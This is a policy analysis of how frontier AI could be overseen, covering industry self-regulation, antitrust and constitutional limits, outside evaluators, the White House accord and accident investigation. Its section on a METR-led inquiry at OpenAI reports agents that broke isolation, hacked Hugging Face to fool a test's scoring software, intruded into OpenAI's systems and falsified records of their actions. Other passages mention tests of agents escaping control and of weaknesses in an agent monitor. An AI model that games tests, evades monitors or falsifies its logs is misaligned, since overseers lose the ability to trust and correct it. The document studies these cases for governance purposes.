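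TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out another gap: Hassabis wants to cover every frontier model but doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. The body would have some influence over developers that want access to the American market, much less over one that publishes its model for anyone to download, and almost none over a government that builds a model for its own armed forces.

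### From a White House draft to a private plan

The proposal had powerful supporters within days, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licence for AI, thought it better than direct government regulation. Their enthusiasm had a lot to do with the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the month before. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request, and that OpenAI and Anthropic considered officials' demands excessive.

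Eastland and Cook's sources said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give banks that feared AI-assisted cyberattacks a bigger role in setting safety standards, alongside the developers. That could be useful, since banks pay for AI but also suffer when criminals misuse it. But the sources left unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

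By August, officials were circulating a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, two people who had seen it told The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also described the draft as stalled by the end of the month. Unnamed people told Hindustan Times (*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*) that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk had spoken to President Trump about an industry-funded regulator and stalled it. If this was the same plan, Musk helped stall an idea he had publicly praised two months earlier.

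An order could not have created a true equivalent of FINRA anyway. The SEC supervises FINRA under a law about brokers and dealers, and no similar law covers AI developers. A president could invite companies to join a new body and tell agencies to work with it, but only Congress could make membership a condition of doing business.

The three developers then went ahead without the government. Stan relays reports that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its founders had considered several well-known people for chief executive but had not explained how it would enforce anything.

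| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Hassabis publishes his proposal | His essay |
| 17 July | White House reviews a plan for a body under the SEC | Unnamed people |
| August | Draft executive order circulates and stalls | Unnamed people, two of whom saw a draft |
| Mid-September | Report that three technology executives stalled an industry-funded regulator | Unnamed people |
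| 15 September | OpenAI confirms work on a body with Anthropic and Google | OpenAI |
| 24 September | Report of the Standards Authority's tentative name, lack of government oversight and planned launch by early 2027 | Unnamed people |
| 4 December | No confirmed launch | Public record |

Hassabis told Axios in July that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. It could still launch by then, but it would be a private group without the supervision he described.

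### Five questions for the design

In July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out five problems for any such body in the Council on Foreign Relations article: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They don't object to a private body that reports to the SEC, but warn that a badly designed one might have to be rebuilt after its first crisis.

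Industry funding threatens independence, and evidence from auditors and rating agencies gives good reason to take the threat seriously. A majority of public members on the board helps, but those members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, a problem Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call composition drift. An AI professor on the board might start a company that depends on a developer's models, or take a research grant from a developer. Most experts in the field have such ties, so the body would need to check for conflicts every year, not only when it appoints someone.

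FINRA offers little guidance on national security, because its examiners handle sensitive financial records, while an AI tester's findings might reveal how to attack a country. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy fear that too much secrecy would turn the body into an arm of the intelligence agencies without the usual protections. But if the body avoided dangerous subjects, the government might first learn of a model's abilities from an enemy. Hassabis proposes involving federal agencies and national laboratories in the most sensitive tests. A body without government supervision would need a separate agreement with them, and its staff would need security clearances that only the government can grant.

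Legitimacy matters to the public as well as to foreign governments. People may not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis's tests mostly concern cyberattacks, weapons and deception. A narrow remit is probably right for a new body with few testers, but it would be wrong to present a pass as proof that a model is good for society.

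The voluntary stage is weakest on access. FINRA can demand a member's records, and a member that refuses risks expulsion from the industry. The Standards Authority could write a similar duty into its membership contracts, but a developer could leave rather than comply. Skilled testers are also scarce, and most work for the companies.

The regular updates in Hassabis's plan would help with tests that have become too easy, but not with a model that behaves differently after release because its developer has given it new tools. The plan has developers and the body work together on critical weaknesses found after release, but it doesn't require a new review when a model changes.

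Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would split the overseer's work among three separately funded organisations, one each for safety standards, testing infrastructure and evaluation. Hassabis would put all three functions in one organisation and have industry pay for most of them.

A separate organisation to write the standards would be cheap. At the audit regulator's average cost of about $443,000 per employee, a staff of 30 would cost around $13 million a year. Philanthropists or Congress could easily pay that, and developers could still provide the computing power, which costs far more. The main disadvantage is slower learning, because testers find out which standards don't work and a separate organisation might take months to act on their reports. Regular staff exchanges could shorten that delay, but the developers' money would still have to stay out of the standards budget.

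### The antitrust objection

American antitrust law bars agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its harm to competition, so an agreement on how to test whether AI models can help someone build biological weapons would probably be lawful. A coordinated slowdown is much riskier legally, because rivals who agree to hold back products are doing what a cartel does, even if their reasons are good.

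Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate. He meant that strict rules can protect large companies from smaller ones that can't afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had made a similar accusation days earlier, calling the largest American developers a "cartel" that used safety as a cover, The Straits Times reported.

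Both men have interests of their own, since Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises and Ferguson serves a president who opposes regulation. But Ferguson can also act. The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Past cases support the concern. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and to vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic pipes failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that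 the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

An AI standards body could be misused in the same way. Large developers could support a test that costs $20 million to run, which Google could easily afford but which would ruin a start-up. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so most start-ups would be safe from this at first. The risk would be greatest for companies about to reach the frontier, such as a small developer with one very good model.

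Government supervision would reduce the legal risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that brokers who agreed on fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC supervised the arrangement. The developers gave up that protection by deciding to proceed alone. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards organisations can face, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. It also covers only organisations with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, so a body run by three developers might not qualify.

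*Gordon* also shows that an agency supervising an industry's agreement can end up protecting it. Brokers on the exchange had fixed their commissions since 1792, and the SEC tolerated this for about 40 years before ending the practice in 1975. Any exemption for AI should therefore be narrow and temporary. It could cover shared tests, incident reports and a slowdown that a public official has approved in writing, while leaving prices, customers and hiring under the ordinary law.

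Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a smaller form of cooperation, a binding agreement under which each would look for weaknesses in the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. INPO's visiting engineers do something similar. But each company would reach the other's models only through the connection that paying customers use, so its testers could not see the models' internal workings or any model still in development.

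### Limits on a private regulator's power

If Congress made Hassabis's tests compulsory, a private body could decide whether a company may sell its main product. The Constitution limits how much of this power Congress can give to private parties. Courts have generally accepted private regulators that work under a government agency's control, which is why the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help calculate the telephone levy.

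*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested how close that control must be. In 2022, a FINRA panel ordered Alpine, a small brokerage in Utah, expelled for misusing customers' money. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of continuing the misconduct and began faster proceedings that could have expelled it immediately. Alpine argued that a private body could not put it out of business before the government had reviewed the case. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington found that this argument would probably succeed and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine through those proceedings until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's further appeal in 2025.

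The ruling was preliminary. It did not affect FINRA's fines or ordinary discipline, or settle whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional. But it concerned the kind of decision that matters most in AI. An order that keeps a model off the market for months could ruin a company with one product, much as expulsion could have ruined Alpine.

Congress could deal with this by giving the final decision to a federal official. The private body would test the model and recommend a stop, and the official would have to confirm it within, say, 24 hours. That would be quick enough for most releases, but the official would need technical staff to assess each recommendation rather than simply approve it. As under a recall system, the official could still protect a favoured company by doing nothing.

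Courts look at a private regulator's rules as well as its penalties. In 2020 Congress created another private regulator, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, and put it under the FTC. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in November 2022 that the FTC had too little power over the authority's rules. The next month, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them. An AI law should give the overseeing agency that power from the start.

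The Standards Authority as now planned would mostly avoid these limits, because members would join by choice and it would exercise no government power. For the same reason, a developer could ignore its decisions. The Authority could expel a member, but the developer would lose only some prestige unless customers, insurers or investors insisted on membership. Microsoft, for example, could refuse to sell models that hadn't passed. Large buyers could make a private standard hard to ignore, but they would also give whoever wrote it more power over competitors and strengthen the antitrust objection.

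### Talent, computing power and speed

Governments struggle to hire and keep the right people, which gives supporters of a self-regulatory organisation a good answer to some of this criticism. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. A private body could have hired Burns and paid him closer to what developers offer. It could also borrow engineers from its members for a few months at a time, as INPO does.

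Computing power is a similar problem. Testers need a lot of it to run thousands of attempts at a difficult task, and developers own or rent most of the suitable hardware. A levy could pay for it, but members of a private body could supply it immediately.

These arguments explain why an overseer needs the industry's money and skills, but they don't justify letting the industry control it. The PCAOB is also funded by the industry it oversees, and it has long paid more than the civil service. But the SEC appoints its board, only two of the five members may be certified accountants, and the audit firms don't elect any members. An AI overseer built that way could hire the same engineers as Hassabis's body. Amodei's proposed federal agency could also use private testers, so he and Hassabis disagree more about who has the authority to act on the test results than about who runs the tests.

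The argument from speed is strongest for changing tests, because an unsupervised body could replace a useless benchmark overnight. Under rules like FINRA's, a supervisor could take up to 240 days to review a new test. If it took that long, the leading model would typically change about five times before the test took effect. But FINRA also has a faster procedure, which would suit AI tests well. The body could put a new test into use immediately, and the supervisor could suspend it within 60 days if it was unfair or badly designed. Changes to the list of dangers, or to the level of risk that blocks a release, could go through the slower process.

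A private body can also start without waiting for Congress. Kahn concludes that a version of FINRA might not be the best model for AI but could be the closest thing available under the current administration. That is a fair reason to let developers begin shared testing now, but it doesn't justify Congress leaving the arrangement as it is, because members that have grown used to being able to leave will have little reason to ask for mandatory membership.

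## Can nonprofit evaluators and hired auditors do the job?

While Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their Standards Authority, outside evaluators already test their models, review their risk reports and investigate some of their accidents. No federal law gives these evaluators a right of access, so they work under agreements with each developer that set what they can see, for how long, and who decides what the public learns.

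### Access by agreement

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside the companies could escape control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could have non-public information removed, and each had a "silent exit option" that let it leave the pilot quietly. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response.

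The option to exit silently made joining less risky for a company, but it means readers can't tell whether any other company joined and then withdrew. METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with developers and that this influenced the pilot's design.

That need hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

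An evaluator that feared losing access would have been tempted to soften both findings. The findings are good evidence that a private evaluator can publicly disagree with the company it reviews, at least when that company asked for the review. They don't show much about how a less willing developer would react.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers working on it, who refer to it by a code name. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

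### Donations or fees

METR is funded mainly by donations and has never taken money from an AI company. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

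Other supporters are individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in Anthropic in 2025. Their gifts create a far weaker tie to Anthropic than a fee from the company would. But they show how hard it is to find rich donors who care about AI and have no connection to anyone who profits from it.

METR's income has grown quickly. In October 2024, a group of donors called the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for a joint project on testing AI systems, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, more than four times METR's share of the 2024 funding.

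At the audit regulator's average cost of about $443,000 per employee, $71 million would pay for 160 people for a year. METR's website lists 25 technical staff in addition to its leaders. The commitments may cover several years, and some of the money will go on computing, but hiring is probably harder than finding money. Barnes, METR's founder, writes that it has to compete with the laboratories for people who understand how developers train models and build safeguards.

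Commercial evaluators charge for their work. Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive people, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as checkers in older industries are, and should manage the resulting conflicts of interest with clear policies. Fees have a practical advantage, since an evaluator's income rises with the number of models it tests and doesn't depend on what interests donors that year. Commercial evaluators can also raise money from investors. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, raised $80 million in 2025.

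But few companies buy these tests, so a paid evaluator has much the same reason to please its clients as Gujarat's auditors had. METR avoids that pressure, though a developer that dislikes its report can still deny it access next time.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can achieve with the developer's consent. OpenAI's agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to attack software through a specified flaw. METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of the investigation on 29 July, just over two weeks after the break-in ended. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their report on 26 August.

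METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answered questions that no ordinary model test could have. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't be exploited. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could fool it. Some also learned to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small examples of this.

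The original plan was for two days on site. During its first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team used the extra data to correct some basic errors. Until the third visit, for example, it thought that the word "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project. It was actually a name used by an agent that had directed much of the work.

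The two sides had agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair thing to ask, though a company might also hope to hear that the test was partly to blame. Everything else was outside the investigation:

- earlier incidents during training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May;
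- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident.

The team also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request data and rely on nine OpenAI researchers to explain how colleagues had assembled it. The team traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity, which was a useful check on whether OpenAI had left much out.

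Three people couldn't read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing, and that the team could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI gave the team free credits to use its models, which METR estimates cost OpenAI about $400,000. METR doesn't count the credits as payment, and they could only be used to run models. But the team could not have done the work without them, so OpenAI controlled both the evidence and the tools used to analyze it.

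OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits something more troubling: it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. METR stands by its findings, but a public investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry.

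In a fuller inquiry, evaluators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the company's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. By then, the developer might have released another model trained in a similar way. It would help to write a short report on the facts first, then a longer one on the causes. But the second report requires more from the developer, after public attention has moved on.

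### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's answer in September was to let evaluators stay, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

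METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News describes two lower tiers at Anthropic. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without the company's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. When "independent experts" are said to have reviewed a model, it therefore matters which tier they were in.

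Another METR project shows why the publishing terms matter. Between mid-August and late October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

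Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. This reason is serious, but also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Investors might even welcome the news that its research had doubled in speed, and few outsiders can judge whether METR's evidence supports that estimate.

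McCandlish said this project was separate from the embedded team, whose terms are better.

| Work | Time | Access | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Six days on site | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Any non-public information |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic | About 11 weeks | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information |
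| Embedded team at Anthropic | Continuing | Close to an employee's | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |

In all three cases, METR can tell readers that the company removed something. The embedded team can also say whether it thinks a removal was justified, and Anthropic has waived any right to block its reports. The first real test will come when METR wants to publish something about training methods that Anthropic considers a trade secret, because the two sides could disagree about what counts as "model architecture".

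"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and to miss whatever they have no time to read. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators keep inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank inspectors also work for a government that can punish the bank, while Anthropic could end METR's access by asking for the laptops back.

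The other evaluators that Anthropic names include Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that one client's fees hardly matter to it. But it also helps other companies adopt Claude, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A report that damaged customers' trust in Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Separate teams can reduce this problem, as they do at accounting firms, but those firms also have a public inspector to check that the separation works.

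One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks at OpenAI attacking the system that monitors the company's agents for misbehaviour. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These visits are valuable and cheap, but a visitor who leaves after three weeks can't see whether the company fixes the weaknesses they found.

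### Staff who talk to evaluators

An evaluator learns a lot from conversations. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on safety, and METR's investigators at OpenAI relied on researchers to explain the data.

In October, OpenAI dismissed some employees. One account links the dismissals to the employees' contact with outside evaluators, while another denies the link. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, whoever receives them. But even an unproven link could make an engineer hesitate to tell an evaluator about a failed test.

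Agreements with evaluators could make this less risky for employees. They could list subjects that employees may discuss without asking a manager, and require someone outside management to review any dismissal that follows such a conversation. These protections would be stronger in law than in a contract between the developer and the evaluator, because the employee is not a party to that contract and might be unable to enforce it.

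### The White House accord

All six companies promised outside evaluation in the one-page accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord describes four layers of control. The companies set most of the dates at their meeting with the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December.

| Layer | What it should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
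| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Review both sets of reports and make sure the company acts on them | Companies "aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. This might be useful if the auditor helps find gaps in the draft standards, but the auditor might later judge controls it helped design, which accounting rules try to prevent.

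The wording also changed between the two meetings. In September, the companies promised to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". In December, according to CNA's summary of the statement, they said they would hire an "external auditor". Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced its agreement with METR, but METR doesn't accept payment, so nobody can hire it in the usual sense. If the companies read the December text strictly, they will turn to commercial firms.

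Supporters see the accord as a sensible start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute post, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. An article in National Law Review says that a duty to have working controls and outside tests may stay useful longer than a detailed rule about how to build a model. The accord itself says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

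The same article points out that companies can choose their own auditors and face no penalty for breaking their promises. The accord also doesn't specify who counts as independent, how to test or what to report, and nothing requires the companies to publish the results.

Critics quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) object to the accord's reliance on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, wants legal liability and regulation instead, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. According to the report, the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. The accord may therefore change least at the companies that were already the most careful.

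A broken promise might still have consequences under other laws. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, so it could bring a case against a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had. Investors could sue a listed company for misleading them. Because both remedies punish false statements, they would do nothing about a developer that hired a lenient auditor and accurately reported that it had passed.

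### Licensed private verifiers

A government could keep private checkers but decide who can be one. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) develops this idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI.

Under their system, the government decides what results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they have a way of achieving those results. Each developer must buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper or less disruptive methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the results. Developers pay for the detailed work, and officials need only enough expertise to judge the regulators.

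Private regulation is attractive because a regulator could change its tests in a week without any change to the public goal. The risk is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. A licence alone wouldn't prevent this, since Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified too.

Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on the government to notice poor results, which works better for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose a careful regulator approves models that each have a 0.2% chance of causing a serious accident, and a careless one approves models with a 2% chance. After each has approved ten models, the chance that none has caused a serious accident is 98% for the careful regulator and 82% for the careless one. Both would probably have clean records, and the careless one might have more customers. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, as the PCAOB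 inspects auditors, and would need many of the technical specialists that the system was meant to let it do without.

Legislators in California (SB 813 and AB 1405) and Illinois (SB 315) have taken up related ideas. The two California bills show how much the value of an approval can vary.

The 2025 version of SB 813 let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each body would need a plan for keeping risks acceptable and enough independence from the industry, and could lose its status if it failed on either. The state could charge these bodies fees to cover its own costs, and they would presumably charge developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would have a defence in court if someone sued them over an injury or damaged property.

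That reward could be worth a great deal to a company whose product might harm thousands of people, and it gives developers a reason to volunteer, which the White House accord does not. But it shifts part of the risk of a bad certificate to injured people, who had no say in choosing the certifier. Developers would also most want certificates for the models that worried them most. A safer version would withdraw the defence if the developer had kept relevant information from the certifier, and would make a negligent certifier pay part of the damages.

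AB 1405 covered auditors and gave developers no such protection. Under the 2025 text, people who audit AI systems would enrol with California's Government Operations Agency and pay a fee. The agency would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. Enrolment would identify auditors to the state, which is useful when someone wants to complain, but it would not show that they could find a hidden danger in a frontier model. Clients would still choose and pay their auditors, so an overseer that wanted to go further could combine the list with a central pool and assign auditors from it.

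Licensing verifiers works only to the extent that the state is willing to refuse a licence. If only three or four organisations can do the most difficult tests, withdrawing one licence could remove a quarter or more of the country's capacity and delay every developer's next model. Officials and verifiers would both know this, making the threat of withdrawal less credible. Paying to train new evaluators may therefore do as much to discipline verifiers as a tougher licensing law.

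### Four levels of assurance

Customers and officials also need to know how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, addresses this. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that develops audit standards and doesn't plan to carry out audits itself. Unlike METR, the institute has accepted donations from employees of frontier developers, provided they aren't executives.

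Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4.

A Level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of what the developer says on trust. It resembles the better outside evaluations that already exist, and Brundage and colleagues propose it as a minimum for frontier developers. They want the most advanced developers to reach Level 2 soon. At that level, auditors look further into the company and test more of its claims against evidence. At Levels 3 and 4, auditors rely less and less on the developer's honesty. Level 4 checks would be continuous and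 would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and they could support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. They would require new technical methods as well as more access.

The six-day assessment at OpenAI, which used data the company had gathered, would probably count as Level 1, despite the quality of the work. METR's embedded team at Anthropic may come closer to Level 2, because its members can trace a claim through the company's documents and ask different people about it. Evaluators could not detect a determined effort to mislead them under either arrangement.

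The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a full audit. They could also help with the price, since insurers and large customers could ask for a particular level and developers would know what they were paying for. But a company might choose Level 2 on paper and then give the auditors slow computers, late documents and nervous staff, so someone would have to check that the audit met its stated level.

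The White House accord doesn't mention levels. One company could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring a firm for a short review that accepts most of the company's claims unchecked, and another by inviting a team in for a year. The Super Intelligence Force could make the difference visible by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, fee, length of access and right to publish. None of this would reveal a trade secret.

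## How can a fast body be made to answer for its decisions?

If each company published its auditor's name and fee, outsiders could question the company more closely. Overseers should be questioned too, and aviation, finance and the intelligence agencies have tried several ways to question theirs without slowing urgent decisions.

### Emergency orders and quick reviews

On 6 January 2024, the day after a panel covering a door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that type. It held no hearing first, but it published the order and told airlines that each aircraft could fly again after passing an inspection. It approved the inspection method on 24 January.

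That grounding lasted 18 days, the same as the controls on Claude Fable 5. But the airlines knew from the first day what danger the FAA saw and what would end the grounding, whereas Anthropic's letter gave no details.

American law provides a fast appeal when the FAA suspends a pilot's or an airline's licence in an emergency. Normally a suspension waits until the appeal is over. An emergency suspension applies at once, but the licence holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether there really is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and settle the whole appeal within 60 days. Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Pilots had lobbied for it after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a celebrated stunt pilot, over his mental fitness. He didn't get his medical certificate back until 1995.

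The review doesn't delay the order, so if the order is wrong, the licence holder loses about a week before the board can lift it. For a developer, a week is a seventh of the time a leading model typically stays ahead. That is a real loss, but far smaller than waiting years for a court. Five days is too short to repeat complicated tests, so someone reviewing an order against an AI developer could only ask whether the evidence justified a temporary stop.

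### Stops that start automatically

An overseer can also debate and set its response before an emergency. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous close, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The exchanges proposed these thresholds in September 2011, and the rules took effect in April 2013 after public comment and SEC approval. That process was slow, but in March 2020 the rules stopped trading on four days without anyone having to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues favor such rules because people write them while calm.

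A badly chosen trigger can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market shut, which pushed prices towards the limit. The rule closed the markets twice in four trading days, and the authorities then dropped it.

An equivalent rule for AI might hold back any model that takes over a particular mock computer network without help. But everyone sees the same share index at the same moment, while a model's score depends on its tools, the number of attempts and the skill of the testers. The rule should therefore start a short pause in which people examine the result, and the overseer should be able to suspend a faulty rule as quickly as China did.

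### A separate accident investigator

The FAA's order in January 2024 kept people safe, but the agency was a poor choice to investigate the accident because its own inspectors might have missed something, so the NTSB did it instead. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies, including the FAA. The board can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft.

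In a preliminary report on 6 February 2024, a month after the accident, the board said that four bolts meant to hold the cover in place appeared to have been missing. It published its full conclusions in June 2025, almost 18 months after the accident, and blamed Boeing's training and supervision of workers as well as the FAA. The long wait did not delay the response, because the FAA had already acted and airlines already knew about the bolts.

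Boeing helped with the investigation. Under the board's party system, companies and unions with relevant knowledge help collect the facts but take no part in the analysis, and they can't send lawyers. People suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions in court, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate. Companies still need some pressure, though. In March 2024 the board's chair complained to a Senate committee that Boeing still hadn't named the 25 people who worked on its doors at the factory, and Boeing soon supplied the names.

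In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood published about as quickly as the NTSB publishes its preliminary reports, but they could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A public AI investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the rest, including a preserved copy of the model that OpenAI had shut down, and then spent a year investigating the causes.

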